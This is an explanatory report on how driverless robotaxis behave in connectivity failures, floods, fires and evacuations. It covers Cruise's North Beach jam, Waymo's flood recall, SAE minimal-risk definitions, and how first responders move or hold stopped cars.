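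Cruise first blamed the mobile network. The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach* reports that a Cruise manager told city supervisor Aaron Peskin that the Outside Lands music festival had disrupted LTE service and the company's remote advisers' ability to route cars. The festival was about four miles (6 kilometres) away. Police also attributed the connection trouble to the crowds, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023).

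Within a week, Cruise changed its account. It told KTVU (*Outside Lands not to blame*, 2023) that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with the first car, which stopped and waited for remote advice. According to Cruise, more pedestrians then got in its way, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. The company said limited bandwidth had slowed the advice to several cars but had not started the jam. It added that its cars could drive without remote advisers and would try to pull off the road if the network failed.

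People still cite North Beach as a case of cars freezing because they lost their connection. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a simultaneous failure of about ten cars and recommends that failed cars pull over before stopping. This is good advice for a disconnected car on an open road, but it would have done little for a car with people standing in front of it on a narrow street, or for the cars stuck behind it.

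The revised account of how the jam began is more plausible because it explains why the cars were bunched together. It also suited Cruise to blame a pedestrian. Peskin replied that, whatever had stopped the cars, the remote advisers could not reach them in time to get them moving, and Cruise's own statement supports this.

### Whether a stop in a live lane counts

SAE's document J3016 defines the automation levels. Its April 2021 revision, J3016_202104, was still current at the end of 2025. The SAE magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) reported that the revision clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support.

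J3016 defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an ADS may bring the vehicle to make a crash less likely "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". An earlier version of the definition, quoted in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), did not require the vehicle to stop, and neither version specifies where the vehicle should be.

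The definition also counts only the risk of a crash, so a car that holds up an ambulance without hitting anything may satisfy it. The definition in *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, covers "a collision or other loss", which could include a patient's worsening condition. China's draft rules of February 2026 for Level 3 cars describe a strategy that can move the car out of other vehicles' way before it stops, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

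In a 2022 essay for Stanford CIS, Bryant Walker Smith proposes that J3016 set a minimum by splitting the term "minimal risk condition" in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach given all its limitations, including those of its automated driving system (ADS). The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring the limitations of the ADS. This means stopping outside any active traffic lane unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

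Smith gives three examples. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be unable to reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane can meet both definitions. The same is true if a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable. But if a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the car may still be able to roll to the shoulder but be unable to tell whether the way is clear. Stopping in the lane is then the best the car can do, but less than one should expect of it. Smith considers this a failure of the ADS, even if nobody is to blame.

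The distinction matters because a Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without a human driver. If that condition is whatever state the system can manage, every system that can stop qualifies as Level 4. No separate Level 3 would remain, because the usual example of Level 3 is a car that stops in its lane when the human fails to take over. Smith would apply the same expectation at both levels, with the human responsible for meeting it at Level 3 and the ADS at Level 4.

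On this reasoning, if the Wuhan cars stopped in fast lanes only because they could not reach a server, they did not reach the expected condition. The roads were open, and the cars were apparently in working order. Needing a server to leave the lane is a limitation of the ADS, much like the inadequate backup power supply that Smith mentions. Stopping is easier to justify for the first Cruise car in North Beach, because people and parked vehicles may have left it nowhere to go.

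Smith classifies a car by what it does reliably. Any system will occasionally fail, so in his view one bad stop does not turn a Level 4 car into a Level 3 car. The Level 3 label he suggested after the blackout would fit only cars that routinely wait for help in a live lane. An empty car has nobody on board to provide the human fallback that Level 3 requires.

He concedes that the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. A mobile network is even harder to classify, because it is outside the car but the ADS may be built to depend on it. Still, his proposal is better than the current wording, which allows a company to lower the standard by building a less capable car. SAE may be moving toward a looser standard. After the San Francisco blackout, Smith warned that the term might soon become "mitigated risk condition",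 which sounds easier to satisfy.

### The case for stopping when unsure

Stopping is often right because a stationary car cannot run anyone over, and a slow one does much less damage than a fast one. If the software detects that its sensors may be unreliable, driving any further means relying on information that may be wrong. Tandon and colleagues accept this reasoning for mechanical failures and for sensors degraded by bad weather.

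Trying to clear the road can also injure people. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it as it tried to pull over. Staying in the lane would have been far better. A car needs to reliably detect what is around and beneath it before it moves aside, and it often can't do this after a collision.

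A stop that is safest for the passenger may endanger other road users by forcing a bus into the oncoming lane or leaving a following driver too little room to brake. Tandon and colleagues argue that a stopping rule assumes the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary car, and that it creates extra work for emergency crews.

The risk of blocking an ambulance also grows with the number of cars that stop. Suppose, as an invented example, that one stopped car has a 0.5% chance of being on a particular ambulance's route. If 100 cars stop at random around the city, the chance that at least one is on the route rises to about 39%. An engineer who tests one car at a time would see only the 0.5% risk.

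Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different failures. A car that may be unable to detect its surroundings should stop almost immediately. A car that has lost only its connection can still drive, and the main reason to stop it is that the company can no longer supervise it. That is a reason to end the trip soon and in a sensible place, but hardly a reason to stop in the middle lane of a ring road.

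China's regulators take a similar view. The June 2026 draft of a mandatory national standard required the onboard system to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance by itself, according to 凤凰网. 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports that the government issued the standard on 30 July and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

### No connection and no free agent

Someone stuck behind a stopped car can't tell whether it has lost its connection or is waiting for a busy remote agent, but the company has quite different ways to deal with each problem.

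| | Lost connection | Too few remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| What the car detects | No messages from the company | A working link but no answer |
| What the company can do from a distance | Almost nothing until the link returns | Send every car an instruction to park or take another route |
| What helps most | Onboard fallbacks and a second network | More agents or fewer questions |

The overloaded company is better placed than one that has lost its link to the cars, provided it uses the link. It knows where its cars are and can tell them all to leave an area without answering each one separately. A company that has lost the link may have only old positions for its cars and has to send people out to them. Shanghai's rules of October 2026 require companies testing driverless cars to send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).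 That would be difficult with 100 cars stopped across a city the size of Wuhan.

One problem can also cause the other. A weak signal slows the agents down, as seems to have happened in North Beach. In Wuhan, many passengers in stopped cars called for help at the same time, and some could not get through. Smith also raises the possibility that during the San Francisco blackout the link and the staff were both working but the cars rejected everything the agents suggested, a problem that a better network or more staff would not fix.

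## Floods, fires and evacuations

After a flood, a wildfire or an earthquake, even a robotaxi with a good connection and an available remote agent can have inaccurate information about the road ahead. Floods are the best documented of these disasters, because they have stranded Waymos in Phoenix, San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco. There is much less evidence on wildfires and evacuations.

### Judging water from a distance

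Whether a car can cross a flooded street depends mainly on the water's depth and speed. The US National Weather Service warns that 12 inches (30 centimetres) of rushing water can carry away most cars. Still water can also lift a car, which floats once it displaces its own weight in water. A 2.2-tonne car with an underside of about 8 square metres would float with its underside 28 centimetres below the surface, as long as no water got in. If the underside sits 17 centimetres above the road, the car would float in water 45 centimetres deep. From a distance, the street may look much the same under 15 centimetres of water, which the car could cross slowly.

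Much of the difficulty comes from reflection. Water reflects most of the light that meets it at a shallow angle. For a sensor 2 metres above the road, the calculated share reflected is nearly 80% for water 50 metres ahead and about 30% for water 10 metres ahead. A camera aimed at the more distant water records mainly reflections of the sky and buildings, and mud in the water usually stops the remaining light from reaching the road. Smooth water also reflects most of a lidar pulse away from the car. The lidar data may then show a gap where the road should be, or a false object below the road if the pulse hits something further on and returns by the same path.

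Speed makes the judgement harder because the software has to decide from farther away. A car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 miles an hour (64 km/h) but only 21 metres from 25 miles an hour (40 km/h). At the longer distance, the water's surface still mostly reflects its surroundings.

When a road floods, the map still shows an ordinary road, which can mislead the planner. But a map that records the road's height could help to measure the water's depth. Still water lies level, so if lidar finds the edge of a pool 50 centimetres above the lowest point of an underpass, the pool is 50 centimetres deep there. This method fails if the water is running downhill or has washed part of the road away. The depth can also be judged from how far the water comes up the wheels of a car crossing ahead. It is unclear how Waymo's cars combine such clues,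 but The Star's *Waymo's self-driving cars are getting stuck in floods* (2026) reports that their software has trouble detecting depth.

### San Antonio, 20 April 2026

San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (11 centimetres) of rain on Monday 20 April 2026, according to WMMO (2026). That night, floodwater swept an empty Waymo off a road with a 40 mph limit and into Salado Creek. Waymo spent most of the following Friday getting it out, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Another Waymo had been caught in high water elsewhere in the city about two weeks earlier, and a storm in Phoenix the previous September had stranded some Waymos with passengers inside.

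According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The report defines the defect as follows: on higher-speed roads, the car may slow down but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 cars, every vehicle in Waymo's fleet capable of driverless operation.

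Perception had worked well enough to raise the doubt, and the car then acted wrongly on it. The report gives no cause, but a simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the planner weighs the harm of stopping needlessly, S, against the harm of entering deep water, L. If *q* is the estimated probability that the water is too deep, stopping is the better choice when

q > S / L

A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road because someone may hit the car from behind. Suppose, for illustration, that driving into dangerous floodwater does 100 units of harm on any road, while a needless stop does 1 unit on a quiet street and 5 on a fast road. The car should then stop when the probability of dangerous floodwater reaches 1% on the quiet street and 5% on the fast road. If the software estimates 3%, the car stops on the quiet street but keeps driving on the fast road. Slowing down is a reasonable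 compromise for a large puddle, but in a current it keeps the car in the water longer.

Engineers could correct this by improving the estimate or by changing the threshold for stopping. A lower threshold would probably have kept the car out of Salado Creek, but it would also make cars stop more often for harmless puddles on roads where stopping is dangerous. A better estimate would avoid that trade-off, but judging depth is a harder problem.

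### Weather limits instead of a repair

Waymo began by restricting where and when its cars could drive on the day of the accident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when flooding was likely. In effect, this narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD) while engineers worked on the software.

Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026) praises Waymo's response as a model for the industry. Waymo paused service in the city, filed a recall within ten days and updated every car remotely. Electrek also points out that human drivers misjudge floodwater. The praise for the speed is fair, but the headline is misleading because the update gave the cars tighter limits, and no software remedy for the defect existed yet.

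The limits proved inadequate a month later. More than 2 inches (5 centimetres) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour of 20 May. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the streets had flooded before any flash flood advisory went out (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). It said one car needed recovery and the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. Footage in Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) showed a Waymo in water almost up to its headlights. CarScoops reports that a Waymo, probably the same one, stood in the water for about an hour, until the level fell and a person could drive the car.

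Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, was riding in another Waymo, which got stuck three times. First it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. It reversed out with help from a remote agent. About 15 minutes later, by her account, it entered a flooded road at normal speed, stopped there for 5 to 10 minutes and then drove out on its own. Finally it came to water under a bridge. Cars were getting through fairly easily on the left, but the Waymo took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, and again needed a remote agent to get out. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, and she finished it in a car with a human driver.

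The Atlanta Journal-Constitution later added Waymo's correction that its agents had suggested the manoeuvres but had not driven the car. Their advice was useful because the car could follow it and back out, but they became involved only after the car had entered the water.

Knudsen's ride suggests a wider problem than the recall describes. The San Antonio car slowed for water it had detected, whereas a car that enters at normal speed has probably missed the water or judged it shallow. The recall also describes higher-speed roads, not places like the church car park. Traffic in the left-hand lane was good evidence of where the water was shallower, and Knudsen's car did not use it properly. Her account comes from one frightening ride, and she could not check the car's internal estimates, but she described specific events and Waymo disputed only who had driven the car.

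The first stop is the most worrying because an autonomous car is supposed to pull over when it cannot determine how to proceed safely. A car park beside a flooded road may be lower than the road, so choosing a safe place to stop in a flood requires data on ground height as well as available space.

Forecasts and alerts also cover only some floods. A burst water main, for example, can flood a street on a dry day, when weather limits would not help. Waymo said official alerts were just one input to its weather monitoring, but it did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to water from such a source.

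Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that by 21 May, Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and that San Antonio had been closed to riders since April. Semafor counted six affected cities by 25 May. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reports that Atlanta's service returned after a week and that riders could again use Waymo in all the affected cities. San Antonio had been without service for about five weeks.

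Bryant Walker Smith told Transport Topics that the pause was right in the short term, but that robotaxi services must eventually cope with bad weather because "the world also needs to function in inclement weather". He expected Waymo to need more data on flooded streets, probably from cars with human supervisors. Such data is slow to collect because severe floods are rare and a company can't responsibly send cars into deep water to find their limit. Simulation and parked sensors may have to supply much of it.

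The status of the permanent remedy is unclear. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, described it as under development and required Waymo to file an amended report on it. Ten days later Waymo said it was still working on software updates for flooded roads. Its recall over freeway construction zones progressed faster. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a software remedy that improved recognition of the zones and slowed the cars near them, and Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. But a finished remedy does not guarantee that incidents will stop. In November California temporarily barred Waymo from freeways after incidents that included three cars entering an active construction zone.

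### San Francisco, 18 November 2026

A Waymo made the opposite error during San Francisco's November storm. At about 10:20 a.m., water was spouting from manholes at Oak and Cole streets and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. The woman who filmed it wrote that this was the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Several Waymos apparently stalled on Oak Street that morning, and The Machine Record reports another disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

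At about the same time, a passenger named Edward Frazer posted that he had spent an hour and a half going from North Beach to Mission Bay. His car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many people were calling at once, which is plausible after the December blackout, though Waymo has not confirmed it.

In San Antonio a Waymo car drove into water it should have avoided, and in San Francisco one stopped at water that other cars were crossing. If depth is hard to estimate, a more cautious threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common. Stopping unnecessarily is much better for a passenger than driving into deep water, but it can still hold up an ambulance on a street with one usable lane. It is not known whether Waymo changed its threshold between the April and November events, so they don't prove that fixing the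 first problem caused the second.

Human drivers had trouble too. At about 10:35 a.m., firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater at Alemany and Bayshore boulevards. Water in part of the Mission District reached about 3 feet (90 centimetres). Waymo suspended its service about 40 minutes after the Oak Street video and had not restarted it by 3 p.m.

Waymo paused service before the next storms arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company announced on Sunday 22 November that it would stop at 4 a.m. on Monday, citing severe rain forecasts and the year's highest tides. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, welcomed the decision. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) described the pause as indefinite. Pausing early was a sensible use of a forecast, but anyone who relied on Waymo for an essential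 trip had to find another way to travel.

### Smoke, fire and broken roads

Thick wildfire smoke can block both cameras and lidar, and radar's resolution is too low to show an officer's hand signal or a fallen power line. An autonomous vehicle usually stops when its sensors become unreliable. This works only if the place where it stops remains safe, and stopping in the path of a fire could kill the passenger.

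The fires of January 2025 destroyed large parts of Pacific Palisades and Altadena, on the edges of Los Angeles. They did little to test robotaxis, because both districts were outside the area where Waymo then carried passengers, and the company seems to have suspended rides for a time as a precaution. The Palisades fire did show how stationary cars can block roads during an evacuation. Drivers stuck in traffic abandoned their cars and fled on foot, and a bulldozer later pushed the cars aside so that fire engines could get through. A stopped driverless car has one advantage over an abandoned one, because its company may be able to get it moving again if it has a working connection and a clear space.

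An earthquake gives almost no warning and can damage roads in ways that sensors can't detect. A cracked overpass may look normal from above, and a car can't tell from its own data whether engineers have inspected it. A missing section of road and a pool of still water can both appear in lidar data as a patch with no returns. The planner should stop the car for either, but after an earthquake there may be many such patches, and some will be water from burst mains.

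### How fast a closure reaches the car

A company can compensate for weak sensing with an emergency geofence, which marks roads its cars should avoid. First, someone has to report the fire or flood, the emergency services have to decide which streets to close, and a dispatcher has to notify the company. The company then marks the area on its map and sends the change to every car. A delay at any step leaves the cars relying on their own sensors.

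Timing has varied widely in the cases so far, from the message San Francisco sent within a minute during the December blackout to the disputed half hour in Austin. In Atlanta, floodwater arrived before the official advisory.

A fire front moving at 5 kilometres an hour, which is possible in strong wind, covers 2.5 kilometres in half an hour. In November 2018, the Camp Fire reached the Californian town of Paradise less than two hours after it started. A half-hour delay in notifying cars may be tolerable for a single closed junction, but a zone drawn around a fire's position when it was first reported would be badly out of date by the time the cars received it. The zone should cover the area the fire could reach before the next update.

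The fleet could supply some of the missing information. If one car detects deep water, the company can route the others away within seconds, which unconnected human drivers could not do as reliably. But a single false detection could also turn the whole fleet away from a passable road. If that road were a neighbourhood's only exit, the company would want a person to check the detection first.

Closure data also covers only part of what changes in an evacuation. Police may turn inbound lanes into outbound ones, wave drivers through red lights and send everyone away from the shortest route. A car that follows its map would not use the reversed lanes, because its map shows them running the other way. Following the car ahead would be better, but ordinary training discourages an ADS, for good reason, from following another car on to the wrong side of the road.

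### The Fourth of July as a rehearsal

No large robotaxi fleet seems to have been through a mass evacuation. The closest event is probably the gridlock that stranded dozens of Waymos in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. The closure of the Golden Gate Bridge removed one way out, and many people reported losing phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco. One witness told the station that he saw about 20 Waymos get stuck, while Waymo said only that extreme congestion had disrupted the operations of "several" vehicles.

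Koopman told the station that a car without communications can't get help, and that Waymo has too few remote assistants to free 100 cars at once. Crowds alone may have caused both problems on the same evening.

Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that several cars ran out of charge and crews had to tow them. An electric car uses little energy standing still, but a robotaxi also has to power its computers and sensors. If these and the air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, four hours in a jam would use 12 kilowatt-hours, or about 13% of a 90 kilowatt-hour battery. If these invented figures are roughly right, the cars that ran out had probably entered the area with low batteries. Keeping cars below, say, 40% charge away from large events would prevent most such failures. The rule would be harder to apply to a wildfire that started late in a busy shift.

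Popa also reports that at least two Waymos drove over lit fireworks. One had passengers, and an empty one caught fire. Nobody was hurt. The planner had treated a burning object as something the car could drive over, which would be a serious mistake on a street with embers and burning debris.

An evacuation would be worse in most respects than the traffic after a fireworks display. People fleeing a fire may have to drive through smoke and may not be able to wait for the traffic to clear. Companies also have far less time to prepare for a fire than for a public holiday.

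### What one stopped car does to an exit road

Suppose, for illustration, that a road out of a town has two outbound lanes that can each carry 1,500 cars an hour, or 3,000 together, and that 2,800 cars an hour arrive. The road is nearly full, but traffic keeps moving.

A robotaxi then stops in one lane. The other lane now carries only 1,200 cars an hour, because drivers have to merge into it. Blocking one of the two lanes has therefore removed 60% of the road's capacity. Each hour, 1,600 more cars arrive than can pass, so a 30-minute stop creates a queue of 800. After the robotaxi moves, the road can carry only 200 more cars an hour than arrive, so the queue takes another four hours to clear.

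| Time in the lane | Longest queue | Time to clear afterwards | Total delay to all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 133 cars | 40 minutes | 50 hours |
| 15 minutes | 400 cars | 2 hours | 450 hours |
| 30 minutes | 800 cars | 4 hours | 1,800 hours |

The total delay grows with the square of how long the car is stopped, so moving it after 5 minutes instead of 30 avoids about 97% of the delay. If there is only one outbound lane, the car blocks all outbound traffic unless drivers use the inbound lane, which fire engines may need.

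In a severe evacuation, the road would be full from the start, with more cars waiting than it could carry. A 30-minute stop would then let 900 fewer cars through and delay everyone behind it by 18 minutes. That delay could be fatal for people at the back of the queue with a fire behind them.

### Suspend the service or keep it running

A company that suspends its service in an evacuation frees road space for other people, but it also leaves some people without a ride, including visitors who came by taxi and residents who have no car, many of whom are old or disabled. So far, Waymo has usually suspended service during floods, power cuts and protests. That was easy to defend when the mayor of San Francisco was asking people to stay at home, but it is harder to defend when the authorities are asking them to leave.

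The risk that robotaxis will block lanes is a stronger objection to continuing service during an evacuation than the usual one, that they add traffic. On the full exit road in the example, 100 additional robotaxis would use 100 places and delay everyone behind them by two minutes. One robotaxi that blocked a lane for half an hour would take up as many places as 900 additional cars. If one trip in 900 ended in such a stop, the average robotaxi trip would use two places instead of one.

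Waymo's record suggests that its cars might fail at a much higher rate than one in 900. In the December blackout, people had to retrieve as many as 63 of the 829 cars in the affected area, or about one in 13. The comparison is rough, because each car made several trips and some of the 63 were parked out of the way. Waymo has also updated the cars' software since. But smoke, reversed lanes and a jammed phone network could make an evacuation harder for them than the blackout was.

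How much robotaxis could help in an evacuation depends on how many people need a ride. San Francisco had an estimated 1,200 or more Waymos in September 2026. If each could take three people to safety and return in two hours, 1,200 of them would carry 1,800 people an hour. At that rate, they could move 5,000 people without cars out of a threatened district in under three hours. Perhaps 200,000 people in the city live in households with no car, and moving all of them would take more than four days. Buses carry far more people in the same road space, so robotaxis would be most useful for collecting people who can't reach a bus stop.

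In the first hours after a warning, while traffic is still moving, a company could send fully charged cars to people who need them and fill every seat. As the exits begin to jam, it should stop sending empty cars in, finish the trips under way and park the rest off the evacuation routes. In California, the freeway ban would limit even the early trips, because Waymo's cars would have to use ordinary streets while the ban lasted.

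The company and the city would have to agree on that plan in advance, perhaps as part of the emergency plans that some regulators now require. Residents without cars also need to know before a fire starts whether a robotaxi will come.

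## How responders move a driverless car or keep it away

Even with a good evacuation plan, some robotaxis will be in the way, and a firefighter or police officer has to move them. SFMTA describes the usual steps in San Francisco, which start with a firefighter trying hand signals. If the car doesn't respond, the firefighter talks to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release the controls so that the firefighter can drive. If nobody can drive the car, it needs a tow truck. Meanwhile, dispatchers can call the company's first responder hotline.

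### From a hand signal to the driver's seat

A hand signal takes one person a few seconds when it works. The car has to recognise the gesture and obey it over the traffic light, and the Waymos queuing near the Austin shooting apparently did not. Police escorting motorcades through San Francisco need far more people. In a letter of 18 December 2025, SFMTA (2025) told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that officers had to stop a motorcycle directly in front of each robotaxi to hold it in place.

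To talk to the company, responders need a working mobile connection, an available staff member and a speaker loud enough to hear over pumps and sirens. At a scene on 10 August 2023, San Francisco firefighters had to ask, "Can you increase the volume?" before they could ask the company to move its car, according to slides from SFCTA (2023).

According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers its Jaguar cars, remote assistance staff who speak to first responders pass them on to the Event Response team. That team can confirm that the car will stay stopped or explain how to take control of it. Responders can reach the company by phoning its hotline, scanning a QR code next to the wing mirrors or pressing one of the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel. Despite their name, these buttons start a call but do not release the car.

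Waymo asks hotline callers for their name and agency, and for the car's number, licence plate and location. It needs some of these details to identify the car among a thousand white Jaguars. A dispatcher who is not at the scene may have to get the details by radio first, which is unnecessary when someone calls through the car.

To drive the car, the responder asks Waymo's staff to authorise manual mode and proves their identity if asked. The gear selector and parking brake do not work until the staff agree. Culver City Police Department (2024) gives its officers much the same instructions. The process can be quick, as when the Austin officer moved a Waymo within 90 seconds of reaching it.

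### Three and a half minutes in Dallas

In late May 2026 a gas explosion and fire at an apartment building in the Oak Cliff district of Dallas killed three people. More than 100 firefighters worked there at the peak. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes body camera footage of Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda approaching an empty Waymo that sat sideways in a nearby street.

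Banda repeatedly told the car to go forward, then reached in and grabbed the steering wheel. The car began connecting him to support, and he may have pressed a call button, knowingly or not. He told the assistant about the fire and asked for the car to be moved. More than 30 seconds later, the assistant said the system seemed to have a problem. Banda offered to move the car himself, and the assistant first asked for his agency and badge number. He then got in and drove it out of the street. The whole exchange took about three and a half minutes.

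Waymo told KERA News that its car had been making a three-point turn and yielding to traffic, and that the street "remained clear" while other vehicles passed. Cars may well have got past, but a fire engine is wider and much longer and might not have fitted through. The car also took up the deputy constable's time when he was needed elsewhere.

Waymo presumably checks identities so that a thief can't talk its staff into handing over a car. At a confirmed fire, though, it could release the car first and take the badge number afterwards. The car's cameras would record whoever got in, and the company would know where the car went.

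### Cars that a firefighter can't drive

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, so responders cannot drive it away. According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), only the company's remote operators or its field team can switch off autonomous mode. If the vehicle cannot move under its own power, it needs a tow.

The towing crew phones Zoox to confirm that autonomous mode is off, chocks two wheels and attaches straps to the suspension. It then puts a wheeled skate under every tyre and winches the 2,650-kilogram vehicle on to a flatbed truck. The crew needs the skates because even Zoox's field team can't release the parking brake at the scene. Zoox doesn't estimate how long this takes, and the work can't start until the tow truck arrives.

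Pushing the robotaxi aside with another vehicle is faster. Zoox allows this if none of its field staff are available, though it warns that pushing may damage the sensors. Waymo lets responders use "appropriate means" to clear the road in an emergency if they cannot contact the company. Pushing is probably the right choice when a robotaxi blocks the only way to a burning building, because the sensors can be replaced.

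Zoox's vehicle drives equally well in both directions, so it can leave a closed street without the kind of U-turn that put a Waymo across an ambulance's path in Austin.

Responders will meet more vehicles that they can't drive as Tesla adds Cybercabs, which, like Zoox's vehicles, have no steering wheel or pedals. Police in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco told PERF, an American police research organisation, that vehicles and procedures already differ between companies. A crew that has learned to take over a Waymo will need to know that the same steps won't work on a Zoox.

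### Making sure a stopped car stays stopped

Sometimes crews need a robotaxi to stay where it is. SFMTA describes firefighters who reached an overturned car near a San Francisco freeway ramp and found as many as five or six driverless cars lined up close to it. Any movement could have further hurt the injured people in the overturned car. The crew couldn't tell from outside whether the robotaxis would stay still, so it had to put up barriers.

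Firefighters could have contacted the company about each car, but that would have taken several of them or a lot of time. SFMTA wanted the DMV to require a status indicator that responders could see from outside. The DMV had dropped that requirement from its draft rules and kept only an indicator inside the cabin.

Waymo's guide offers a simpler method, which is to open a door. Waymo's cars will not drive themselves while a door is open, so responders can work around them safely, but the company can't move them remotely either. If the doors are locked, the responder has to call Waymo or break a window. Green lights on the outside of Zoox's vehicle show that it is in autonomous mode. Zoox's operators can also play recorded messages through the outside speakers to warn that the vehicle is about to move or confirm that it won't.

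SFMTA also reports that robotaxis drove too close to another San Francisco emergency and then could not leave because crews and equipment were too close to the cars. A human driver would probably have asked a firefighter to step aside.

### Thirty-one calls to the hotline

San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. during the December 2025 blackout. According to SFMTA, the calls lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and most of that time was spent on hold. The average call lasted five minutes, or about three and a half minutes excluding one 53-minute call.

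The dispatchers had little time to spare. They received 3,978 calls to the emergency line that day, compared with 2,785 on an average day.

Six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, the city sent robotaxi companies several "avoid the area" messages in about four hours. Dispatchers also made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after Mayor Daniel Lurie sent a text. In December, Lurie again contacted the company's executives and got through almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Having the mayor contact executives is a useful last resort, but it can't help a dispatcher who needs one car moved within two minutes.

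The number of calls does not explain the delays. Thirty-one calls in five hours is about six an hour. If each took three minutes, they would have kept one person busy for less than a third of the time. If the calls had arrived at random and two people had been reserved for them, only about 4% of callers would have had to wait. Real calls come in clusters, and police at the scene may also have used the hotline, but a handful of reserved staff should have been enough.

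According to SFCTA, Waymo told the March 2026 hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its responses to hotline calls. The hotline and the service handling the cars' requests therefore appear to have shared staff or some other limited resource. That is a serious weakness, because first responders are most likely to need the hotline when many cars are in trouble.

The company apologised at the hearing. It had set up its triage system and given its hotline staff more training, but neither measure guarantees that someone will be free to answer.

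Waymo also trains first responders. Three days after the blackout, it said it had trained more than 25,000. Its web page *First Responders* later put the total at more than 35,000 people at over 150 agencies, all trained in person. GHSA, which represents state highway safety offices, has worked with Waymo on an online course for responders, including tow-truck operators. Training can save time at the car because a firefighter who knows about the call buttons can use them right away, but it doesn't shorten the hold time.

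No company appears to have published hotline response times since the blackout, so it is unclear whether Waymo's changes have worked. California now requires companies to answer within 30 seconds. In its December letter, SFMTA had asked for monthly reports showing how many calls companies answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, but the DMV's draft relied on companies to certify their own compliance. In an earlier letter dated 9 June 2025, SFMTA (2025) pointed out that the draft required backup networks for a company's links to its cars and passengers, but not for its link to first responders.

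### How an emergency geofence works

To keep driverless cars away from an emergency, an official sends the company a notice that defines an area and how long cars should avoid it. By October 2023, San Francisco's emergency management department was sending robotaxi companies electronic notices with a location and a distance to stay away, according to SFCTA. California's statute, reproduced by FindLaw, now requires a company to respond to such a notice within two minutes by directing its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

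Once the cars receive the new zone, their routing software can treat the streets inside it as closed, and the company can stop accepting pickups there.

A simple estimate shows why minutes matter. If cars drive in random directions, they enter a circular zone at a rate of

2 × radius × speed × number of cars per unit area

If the radius is 300 metres, the cars average 15 kilometres an hour, and there are eight moving robotaxis per square kilometre, about 72 cars an hour would enter the zone. That density is roughly what 1,000 cars spread evenly across San Francisco would produce. Two or three cars would enter before a notice took effect if that took two minutes, and about 36 would if it took half an hour. On an open street most of them would soon drive out again, but at an emergency scene some would reach a blocked road and get stuck.

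About two robotaxis would already be inside the area when the official sent the notice. Telling them to leave could send them past the fire engines or over a hose, so a car safely parked at the kerb might do less harm by staying. Deciding whether a car should leave or stay requires current information about the scene, which the notice may not include.

A company can easily cancel a trip that hasn't started, but the choice is harder once someone is in the car, because they may be trying to reach a home or a relative inside the zone. Dropping passengers at the edge is usually reasonable, unless it would strand a disabled passenger or leave someone beside a fire. During the blackout, Waymo's protocol was to finish trips under way, which is a sensible default unless the car would have to drive through the scene.

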